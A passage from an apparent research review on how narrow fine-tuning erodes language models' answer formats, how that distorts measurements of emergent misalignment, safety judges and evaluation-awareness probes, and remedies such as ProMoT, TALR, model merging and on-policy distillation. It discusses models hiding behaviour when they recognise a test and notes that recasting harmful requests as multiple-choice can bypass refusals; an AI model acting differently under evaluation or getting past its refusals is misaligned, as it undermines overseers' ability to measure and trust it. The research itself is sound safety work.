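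A misalignment direction may partly reflect the form of the data that produced it rather than only bad character, and the practical effect could be large. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent.

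Judge models can also rate replies as misaligned after training on harmless but unusual data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on answers with scatological themes. Judge models rated 5.9 percent of the coherent replies as misaligned after the aesthetic training and 4.5 percent after the scatological training. Gupta and colleagues treat these rates as a baseline for harmless shifts in training data. But the aesthetic data may not be a neutral control, because Li, Dai and colleagues used the same kind of data to cause emergent misalignment.

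The scoring method can affect the measured misalignment rate as much as the data does. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same replies with different judge models and different rules for scores at the cutoff, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. A difference of several percentage points between two papers may therefore come entirely from how they scored replies.

### Separating misalignment from lost ability

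*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark built to make such comparisons more reliable. Its 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team applied it to eight models, each fine-tuned separately on each of 13 datasets, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data.

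For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained a benign control with the same prompts, settings and random seed, but with aligned answers instead of misaligned ones. If the prompts or fine-tuning in general caused the change, it should also appear in the controls.

EMERGE reports the change in each behaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0}$$

Here $r_0$ is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and $r_1$ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 0 to 10 percent gives 0.10, while a rise from 60 to 70 percent gives 0.25, so readers need the original rates to interpret the results.

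Lost ability is a particular concern for four of the behaviours, because the judges compare each reply with a reference answer. For example, a model that has forgotten a fact could appear to hallucinate more. The table shows the average changes for these behaviours.

| Behaviour | After training on misaligned answers | After training on aligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
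| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |

On tests of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, the models trained on misaligned answers lost an average of 1.4 percentage points, and the controls gained 0.1. Domingues and colleagues argue that such a small difference can't explain the gap in behaviour. The IFEval scores support this, since no dataset lowered them by more than 3.6 points on average. As in *CapTrack*, gentle training probably limited the damage to format-following.

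The averages don't rule out an effect of lost ability on individual models' scores. Ministral-3-14B had the largest overall rise in misaligned behaviour, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points on the ability tests, and Domingues and colleagues caution that part of its score may reflect lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability but had a much smaller rise, 0.217.

Coherence also fell, by 23 points for Ministral and 27 for Qwen3-8B. EMERGE excludes incoherent replies from the misalignment rates, which keeps nonsense from counting as bad character. As when unreadable replies are excluded, though, the remaining replies may not be representative.

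The benign controls can't rule out every difference in form. Aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompt may differ in length, confidence or tone, and a model could learn those features along with the content. The judges' agreement with a human annotator was also low on deception, which showed the largest average change. It was only 0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those figures come from a small sample, but they make the deception result less certain than the size of the change suggests.

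### When a safety judge reads a one-letter reply

Fine-tuning a model on very short answers can make an ordinary safety test of it almost meaningless. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on several harmless tasks. Every answer was a letter in one task, ARC, and "True" or "False" in another, BoolQ. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests.

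Some fine-tuned models answered harmful requests with a letter or a single word. When a user asked for help destroying evidence of a murder, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE". Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, labelled this reply unsafe, although it gives the user no help. The researchers found the same problem with many one-letter replies from a Qwen model trained on ARC.

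The next table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard labelled unsafe before and after training on ARC. The last column is for SafeLoRA, which adjusts the trained adapter to preserve safety behaviour.

| Model | Original | After LoRA | After SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 10.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 48.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 35.8 | 18.6 |

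Taken at face value, the results suggest that learning to answer school science questions made the Qwen models much more dangerous. A simple formula shows how incoherent replies could produce such a rise:

$$h_{\text{observed}} = (1-u)h + uf$$

Here $u$ is the share of replies that are incoherent, $h$ is the share of coherent replies that the judge labels unsafe, and $f$ is the share of incoherent replies that it labels unsafe. Suppose $h$ stays at 5 percent, but 60 percent of replies become incoherent and the judge labels half of those unsafe. The observed unsafe rate rises from 5 to 32 percent without any increase in harmful help.

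The same problem can distort tests of a remedy. If SafeLoRA restores full sentences, the unsafe rate may fall because the judge can now read the replies, even if the model is no more likely to refuse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA reduced the incoherence caused by training on ARC and BoolQ, so its apparent safety gains on those tasks need a separate check.

One recommendation is to report a measure of coherence with every safety score and, where possible, to rewrite the safety test in the format of the training task. However, turning a harmful request into a multiple-choice question can itself bypass a model's refusals. The original and rewritten tests measure different things, so researchers should report both results.

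Even when a model's outputs are not obviously incoherent, results from a single fine-tuning run may be unreliable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.

### Mistaking a test's layout for awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which could let it behave differently when tested. Some researchers look for it by training a linear probe to separate the activations for benchmark questions from those for ordinary user requests. But the two kinds of prompt also differ in format, so a successful probe may detect only multiple-choice questions and other standard layouts.

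In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated purpose from layout using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained one probe in the usual way and another on data that included user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and opening lines from a dialogue test. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

| Prompt | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
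|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The usual probe's output tracked the benchmark layout almost perfectly. Rewriting the user requests in a formal academic tone, without that layout, barely changed it.

Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned to recognise the purpose of a prompt is less secure, because the training and test prompts came from the same four sources. The first line of a dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a test, so the probe may have learned the typical style of each source. Testing the probe on new datasets would help settle this. The study also used only one model and linear probes, so it doesn't show that models lack evaluation awareness.

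The same confusion can arise when researchers study behaviour. Suppose a model organism gives harmful advice in conversation but chooses the harmless option in a multiple-choice test. It may have recognised the test and hidden its behaviour, or it may have learned the behaviour only for conversational prompts. Putting the same multiple-choice layout into an ordinary user request would help distinguish these explanations.

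### Controls for studies of values and traits

A researcher who trains a model on reckless money advice and then finds harmful replies on other subjects needs a control model trained on sound advice, with the same questions and chat template and answers of the same length, layout and tone. If both models give harmful replies equally often, the recklessness of the advice is probably not the cause. If only the first model does, the content of the advice probably matters, though the model could still be repeating phrases from its training data.

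The researcher can check for copied habits by searching the replies for training text and asking the same questions in several forms, including some unlike the training data. A preference for risk that appears in free conversation, multiple-choice answers and choices within a longer task is better evidence of a changed disposition than one that appears only in short paragraphs of advice. The researcher should also run these tests on both models with and without their training template and system prompt.

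Incoherent and unreadable replies need their own column in the results, next to the parse rate and instruction-following scores. Researchers can measure the judge's error rate by giving it one-letter, off-topic and garbled replies that people have already marked as harmless. People should also check a sample of the fine-tuned model's replies, because a judge that works well on normal text may fail on damaged text.

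How much evidence a study needs depends on its claim. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between showing that a behaviour occurs, showing that it has harmful effects, and showing what causes it. A count of harmful replies can support the claim that a model often gives reckless advice under certain conditions. To claim that it does so because its values have changed, researchers would need to alter the suspected cause, show that the behaviour changes as predicted, and rule out other explanations, such as the model copying text or no longer following instructions.

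## Preventing and repairing format failure

Developers can try to prevent or fix format failure by changing the training data, the way training updates the weights, the finished model, or the prompts. Some of these options take far more resources than others. Few experiments measured format separately from accuracy, so the evidence for some well-known remedies is indirect.

### Changing the training data

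The household-money file contains only paragraphs of advice. The developer could store each paragraph as the assistant's reply to a user's question, apply the model's own chat template, and include the system prompt used in normal operation. This makes the model less likely to answer in paragraphs when a test prompt lacks that context, but it helps little when the test includes it. Shi and colleagues' models lost the format even with their own chat templates.

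The replies themselves therefore need to vary. The developer could write the advice about the credit card as a paragraph, as a choice of letter and as a JSON field, each after an instruction to use that form. The model then has to use the instruction to predict the reply. Variety also weakens the push toward any single form. In the earlier toy calculation, all the examples shared one gradient component of length 1. If the examples were instead split equally among four forms, with components of length 1 at right angles to one another, the average component would have length $1/\sqrt{4}$, or one half.

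The protection may not extend to answer forms missing from the data, since adding French translation to the true-or-false data didn't preserve mT5's German translation or summarization. No study found so far varies the answer forms in a narrow dataset and then measures parse rates on bare prompts.

Another option is to mix in examples from outside the narrow task. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes training Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents to make an assistant for its staff. After training on documents alone, the model answered 43 percent of questions about the company correctly, up from 18 percent, but its IFEval score fell from 85 to 45 percent. When the team made 30 percent of the data general chat, using prompts from the Tülu 3 dataset and replies that Qwen3-8B had written before the training, the model scored 79 percent on IFEval and 36 percent on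 the company questions.

This is one of the more relevant results for a subset stripped of context, because the documents were raw text and the team scored instruction-following separately from knowledge. However, IFEval covers more than format, and the team didn't report how many replies were unreadable.

Thede and colleagues found less benefit from general data. They trained the same medium-sized models on an equal amount of Tülu 3 data instead of their legal mixture. These models followed instructions slightly less well than the legally trained ones but produced valid formats more often. Some of their other abilities were better and others were worse. Results were also mixed in a second test, which removed the general half of the legal mixture.

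The source of the replies may explain part of the disagreement. Tülu 3's replies came from other writers and models, so they could shift a model away from its usual behavior even while broadening the data. Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-8B's own replies and found that they preserved chat ability better than replies from the larger Qwen3-32B. That experiment also had much more damage to prevent, which left more room for improvement.

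Even a model's own replies don't protect it completely. No mixture kept the original IFEval score, and neither did training on chat data alone. In a separate run, Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions after training only on replies it had written itself. This is surprising, because such data should contain nothing new for the model. If replies $y$ come from the model's own distribution, the average gradient of their log probability is zero:

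$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

However, a batch contains only a few replies, so its gradient is almost never exactly zero. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that each batch moves the weights slightly, so the saved replies no longer match what the current model would write. Consistent with this, decreasing the learning rate during training kept the score from declining indefinitely, though it didn't restore the original score.

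A model can also be a poor source of training examples after fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues tested a method in which a model trains on its own imitations of its old training data. More than 80 percent of the imitations were invalid, were duplicates, or didn't match any real example. Developers should therefore generate examples from the model before fine-tuning it, and check them.

### Moving the answer form out of the weights

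ProMoT, the remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, gives the model somewhere else to store the training format. It has two stages:

1. The developer freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before every input. The soft prompt has little capacity, so it mostly learns the form of the answers.
2. The developer freezes the soft prompt, leaves it in place, and trains the model's weights on the same data.

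The developer removes the soft prompt for inputs that call for another format. The order of the stages matters because of the two-part loss described earlier. If the soft prompt raises the combined probability of "True" and "False" from 1 to 99 percent, the format term falls from 4.6 to 0.01 before the second stage begins. This leaves little format loss for training to reduce by changing the weights.

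The table compares ProMoT with ordinary fine-tuning on the true-or-false dataset RTE. Every test except RTE included one worked example in the prompt. The scoring scales differ between rows.

| Test | Original mT5 | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the training task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| CB ("True", "False" or "Neither") | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |

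ProMoT fully restored the trivia score without weakening the model on its new task, but German translation recovered to only about half its original score. Wang and colleagues' controls showed that the order of the stages was essential. Training the soft prompt and the weights together left the TriviaQA score at 0.75, and training the weights with a random, fixed soft prompt left it at 0.83.

ProMoT worked less well after training on English-to-French translation. The summary score fell from 6.4 to 1.5, although ProMoT still did better than ordinary fine-tuning on most of the other tests. It also adds a training stage, and someone has to decide for each input whether to attach the soft prompt. The researchers counted "True" and "False" outputs for the ordinary model but compared ProMoT by task scores, which don't separate readable answers from correct ones. All the models had fewer than 15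 billion parameters, and mT5 had no instruction tuning, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to current chat models.

Inoculation prompting uses ordinary words for a similar purpose. In the training prompts, the developer tells the model to show the trait that the data would otherwise teach, then leaves out this instruction when people use the model. For the money texts, the instruction could be "Reply with one short paragraph that opens with the recommendation." Suppose the model gives a suitable first token a probability of 0.01 without this instruction and 0.95 with it. Training raises the token's score in proportion to $1-p$, which falls from 0.99 to 0.05 when the instruction is added. Because the model already writes in the required form with the instruction, its weights need to change less to produce it.

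Results with this approach have been uneven. In the experiments described earlier, even adding an irrelevant statement to every training prompt confined some traits but not others. Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation may therefore come from the difference between the training and test prompts, regardless of the instruction's content. Worked examples in the training prompts also failed to protect mT5's trivia score. A real user may write something close to the training instruction and bring the habit back.

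These experiments measured traits or task scores. A developer could test inoculation as a remedy for format failure by training three copies of the model: one with a format instruction, one with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and one with neither. The developer could then compare how often each copy's outputs parse when the prompt contains neither addition.

### Making smaller or more selective changes

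Lowering the learning rate is the simplest change to training. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to do medical calculations from patient notes. The table gives average scores in percent at two learning rates. The general score combines IFEval with tests of mathematics and coding.

| Method | Medical, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000001 | Medical, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000005 |
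|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Averaging with the original weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model trained at the lower learning rate scored 2.4 points lower on the medical task than the one trained at the higher rate, but 31 points higher on the general tests. This is a better trade-off than any of the special methods achieved at the higher rate. All three general tests require a written reply in a usable format, and the general score doesn't separate format from ability, so some of the 31-point difference could come from format.

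To explain why small steps help, Lin and colleagues derived an upper limit on the damage from a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task:

$$\text{damage} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of each step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Only the second term shrinks with smaller steps, so a low learning rate can't rule out damage. In some experiments, it also noticeably lowered the score on the new task.

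TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting) is their method for reducing the damage further. It gives each token in the training replies a weight that depends on the probability $p$ the model already assigns to it:

$$w = p^{1/\tau}$$

TALR sets $\tau$ from the typical loss in the current batch and uses a minimum weight to keep any weight from reaching zero. Suppose $\tau$ is 1. In ordinary training, a token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99 and a token with probability 0.5 gets a push of 0.5. With TALR, the pushes are about 0.01 and 0.25, if the minimum doesn't apply. The less likely token goes from having about twice the influence of the other to having about one twenty-fifth.

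Lin and colleagues found that unlikely tokens come either from missing knowledge or from a style the model wouldn't normally use. The first word of an unfamiliar answer form is often such a token, so TALR should slow the model's shift to that form. It also makes the model learn new facts more slowly, which may explain its lower medical scores. Since TALR gives a token more weight as it becomes more likely, a long training run on uniform answers could still end in format failure.

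*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes reducing the loss on tokens where the model's predictions have low entropy, meaning that it puts most of its probability on a few options. This is meant to avoid "confident conflicts", in which the model strongly expects one word and the training text contains another. If a chat model is almost sure to begin with "Certainly", every training text about money that begins with the advice itself creates such a conflict. When the model can't predict an invented person's city, its entropy is high, so it can still learn the city at full strength. The method could therefore protect answer formats with less harm to learning facts, although its general tests don't establish that it preserves those formats.

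Although training on very short answers has caused severe damage, Lin and colleagues found that on a shopping dataset with four possible labels, models trained on the label alone tolerated a higher learning rate than models trained on reasoning and a label. According to their theory, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of unlikely tokens per example. A bare label has few tokens, so $s$ is small. But the formula doesn't account for whether those tokens take the same form in every example, and that uniformity drives format specialization. Short answers may therefore allow larger steps, but narrow training on them may still be unsafe.

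#### LoRA and frozen layers

LoRA is often used to limit damage, but the evidence that it does so is mixed. Thede and colleagues found that higher adapter ranks and learning rates improved performance on legal tasks but increased the damage elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned less from the company documents than full fine-tuning and still lowered IFEval scores. Shi and colleagues' LoRA models showed a similar trade-off between keeping the format and learning new facts.

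The poor LoRA results in the table may be misleading. Lin and colleagues used the same learning rates for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, although adapters usually need higher ones. The average also includes a general score of exactly 12.4 percent for Gemma at both learning rates, far below its score after ordinary fine-tuning at the lower rate. An adapter that had learned so little is unlikely to have caused so much damage, so the template or scoring may be faulty. Without Gemma, LoRA's general average at the lower rate is 67.4 percent, close to the 70.2 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

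Zheng and colleagues limited the change by freezing the layers closest to the input. In their experiment with fictional people, accuracy on the old questions after training on new people was 11 percent with ordinary training and 44 percent with seven layers frozen and training stopped early. Accuracy on the new questions stayed above 99 percent. The best of the other methods that needed no old data and learned the new questions equally well reached 23 percent on the old questions. Keeping a fifth of the old data and training on it again reached 77 percent.

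They chose the lowest layers because of the weight changes described earlier. A simplified network also gave them a limit on how far the output can move:

$$\text{shift} \le L\varepsilon(1+\delta)^{L-1}\lVert X^0\rVert$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each layer's weights, $\delta$ limits the size of the weights, and $X^0$ is the input. Freezing a layer removes its contribution to the shift. The formula gives no reason to freeze the lowest layers rather than any others, so that choice depends on the measurements.

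The best number of frozen layers varied between tasks. The table shows scores in percent after training on several tasks in sequence.

| Training data | Nothing frozen | One layer frozen after the first task | Three layers frozen throughout | Six layers frozen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight varied instruction tasks | 47.4 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| Corrections to facts | 62.5 | 70.9 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
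| New concepts | 36.0 | 37.0 | 33.7 | 30.3 |

In the test with the "absolutely obedient" Llama model, freezing six layers cut the success rate of harmful requests from 99.8 to 1.2 percent, while freezing three cut it only to 79.6 percent. Zheng and colleagues recommend freezing more layers when the new data resembles tasks the model already handles, and fewer when the form or knowledge is new. A narrow dataset in an unfamiliar form is the second case, where freezing too many layers did harm. None of these scores separates format from accuracy, so a developer would have to measure the effect on parse rate directly.

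### Training on the model's current replies

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate saved text. In on-policy training, the model writes replies during training and learns from a judgement of each one. A popular form is on-policy distillation, in which a second model, the teacher, judges every token. For a token $y_t$ that the student model has written, the training penalty is

$$\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

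The average of this quantity over the student's replies is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two match.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SDFT, in which a model that has seen a demonstration of the task teaches the same model without the demonstration. In principle, this suits narrow data because the teacher can take the content of a text about money from the demonstration and still write in its own style. The student should then be less likely to copy the paragraph form.

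In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learned to solve programming problems either on-policy, from judgements of its current replies, or by imitating successful replies that its self-teacher had written at the start. Imitation produced weaker programming results and more forgetting on a group of tests that included IFEval. This agrees with the decline that Thinking Machines Lab saw when Qwen3-32B trained on its own text, since the imitated replies also came from a version of the model.

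On-policy training isn't automatically safe, however. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) calls on-policy self-distillation powerful but fragile. Reinforcement learning with one reward per reply tends to make conservative changes, and the paper argues that judging every token doesn't necessarily keep this advantage. Self-distillation also depends on what the student already writes, so the variety of the original model's output affects learning, as *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) points out. If the model never mentions an invented fact, training on judgements of its replies gives it little chance to learn that fact.

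### Repairing the finished model

When retraining is too expensive, the developer can try to undo some of the change. The quickest method is merging, which mixes the original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\theta_0 + \lambda\theta_1$$

For a LoRA adapter, the developer can get the same effect by multiplying the adapter by $\lambda$. This involves no training, so trying ten values requires only ten evaluations.

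A toy case shows why a partial merge might restore a format. Suppose the log-odds of opening a reply with "Answer" instead of "Pay" are 4 in the original model and −2 after fine-tuning. If the log-odds change in proportion to $\lambda$, the fraction of the weight change that is kept, they equal $4 - 6\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 1, so the model keeps half of the weight change but again favors "Answer" over "Pay", with a 73 percent chance. Real models may respond less evenly, and half of the weight change may give much less than half of the improvement on the new task.

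Every merge Thede and colleagues tested involved a trade-off between retention, measured as the average of all the abilities in their tests, and gain, measured as performance on legal tasks. Giving the original model more weight increased retention and reduced gain. Their main method, TIES, used only a tenth of the weight changes, and they also tried simple averaging and two other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The curves differed in shape, but all sloped the same way. An average over many abilities could still hide an abrupt recovery of format at some value of $\lambda$, so these results don't rule out the toy case.

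Lin and colleagues' results show that merging models by averaging can undo much of the gain from fine-tuning. At the higher learning rate, averaging raised the general score from 38.1 to 64.4 percent but cut the medical score from 55.8 to 40.1 percent. At the lower rate, it raised the general score by 3.4 points but lost most of the medical improvement.

A short repair run can be more precise. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation on general Tülu 3 prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The household-money model could be repaired the same way. If it opened a reply with "Pay", and it gave that token a probability of 0.8 while the original model gave it 0.01, the penalty would be $\log(0.8/0.01)$, or about 4.4. If it opened with "Answer", and it gave that token 0.1 while the original gave it 0.9, the penalty would be −2.2, which counts as a reward. The repair therefore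 concentrates on tokens where the two models disagree.

The run raised the IFEval score from 79 to 83 percent, 2 points below the original model's. The score on questions about the company also rose, from 36 to 41 percent, even though the repair data contained nothing about the company. The knowledge must already have been in the weights, so the earlier training had also made it harder to use. The repair needs the original model to score every reply, but it doesn't need the original training data.

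This repair started from the model trained on the mixture with chat data. Thinking Machines Lab's table gives no repair result for the model trained on documents alone, whose score had fallen to 45 percent, so it doesn't show whether the method can reverse severe damage. The company sells a training service on which customers can run this method. Ordinary fine-tuning on replies the model wrote before the damage is simpler, and it usually restored most of the lost maths performance in the recovery experiments described earlier.

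Preference training may also repair instruction-following. It nearly removed the decline in Thede and colleagues' Llama models, but its effects on the new task were inconsistent. It raised the smaller Llama model's gain over the original on legal questions from 10 to 19 percent, but turned a 17 percent gain on a medical test of cause and correlation into a 49 percent loss. The researchers also warn that a recovered score could reflect superficial changes such as padding, so evaluators should read some of the repaired replies and check strict format scores as well as general ratings.

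### Changing the prompt or the decoding

Some format failures disappear when the evaluator changes the prompt. The training template usually works best when the model is tested on the task it was trained on. If the test requires another kind of answer, that template may trigger the unwanted format, and a plain prompt or a different system prompt may work better. Trying the combinations on a hundred questions takes little effort and shows whether the failure depends on context.

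Worked examples can help a model recognise the required format, but they don't always override a different format learned strongly during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested the true-or-false model with four worked examples as well as one. With four, it scored 0.11 on TriviaQA, compared with 19.02 for the original model, and its translation scores stayed at zero. Examples are more likely to help a chat model with a milder failure.

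A prefill controls the format more directly. If the evaluator starts the reply with "Answer:", the model doesn't generate the opening, and a letter becomes a likely continuation. But the model can still write "Answer: pay off the card", and a prefill that forces an immediate answer leaves no room for reasoning.

Constrained decoding removes that freedom. At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply and sets the probability of every other token to zero. If $V$ is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token $y$ in that set is

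$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{v \in V} p(v)}$$

Suppose that after "Answer:" the household-money model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.010, 0.030, 0.005 and 0.005, and the other 0.95 goes to words of advice. Restricting the output to the four letters raises B from 3 to 60 percent. The reply will then be valid every time, even from a model that has forgotten the answer, as long as the program doesn't cut it off early. Whether it is correct depends on how the model ranked four options that together had a probability of only 0.05.

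The evaluator can let the model reason freely and apply the format constraint only to the final line. Whether the constraint covers the whole output or just that line, the parse rate is 100 percent by design, so it doesn't show whether the model has recovered the format. The evaluator should therefore report the score without the constraint alongside the constrained score.

#### Letting the original model write the final reply

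SFT-as-Context uses both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The original model then writes the final reply, given the question, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. Neither model needs further training.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports tests on 19 pairs of models. The table shows averages in percent for eight pairs trained on mathematics and three trained to estimate the nutrients in meals. MathIF consists of maths problems that also have formatting requirements, and it scores the maths and the formatting separately.

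| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model | SFT-as-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| MathIF, correct answer | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MathIF, formatting requirements | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| IFEval, maths models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Nutrition reply in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

If correctness and formatting were independent, 20 percent of the original models' MathIF replies would be correct and in the required format, compared with 14 percent after fine-tuning and 29 percent with the SFT-as-Context combination. By this rough estimate, fine-tuning made the models less useful for the complete task, even though it made them better at maths.

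The improvement required the original weights, not just a second attempt. When the fine-tuned nutrition models read their own replies and tried again, only 1.3 percent of the new replies were in the user's language.

The original model can introduce its own format failures. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the original model for all the smaller maths pairs, often returned only a boxed answer, leaving out words or sections that the question required. Seeing a finished solution may have led it to give only the result. On MathIF's formatting measure, these pairs scored 7.5 points below the original model on average, while the 32-billion-parameter pairs scored 1.8 points below.

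Each question needs two replies, and the developer must keep both models available. With a LoRA adapter, one copy of the weights is enough, because the adapter can be on for the first reply and off for the second. The method is unsuitable for studying a fine-tuned model's character, because a different model writes the text the researcher reads.

### An order of steps when a bare test fails

A developer whose fine-tuned model fails a bare test should start with checks that leave the weights alone:

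1. Give the original model the same prompts, then read fifty replies from each model. Count unreadable replies separately, and look for a strict parser, a low token limit or a missing end-of-text token.
2. Repeat the test with and without the chat template and normal system prompt. Then try two or three worked examples and a prefill.
3. Apply constrained decoding to the final answer. If accuracy returns to nearly its old level, the knowledge is probably intact, and the developer may be able to use the model this way without repairing it.
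4. Inspect the training examples as the model received them, after the software applied the template and cut them to length. Check which tokens the loss covered and how many forms the replies took.
5. Reduce the strength of the adapter, or merge the weights, at several settings. Measure the parse rate, accuracy among parsed replies and performance on the new task at each one.
6. If no setting is good enough, run a short repair on varied prompts, using replies from the original model or on-policy distillation with that model as the teacher. Keep the failed test's questions out of the repair data.
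7. If the repair fails or costs too much of the new skill, retrain from the original model with its own template, varied answer forms, on-model chat examples and a lower learning rate.

If the replies become readable at any step but accuracy stays low, the developer should switch to the recovery tests for lost knowledge, because more work on the format is unlikely to restore the correct answers.
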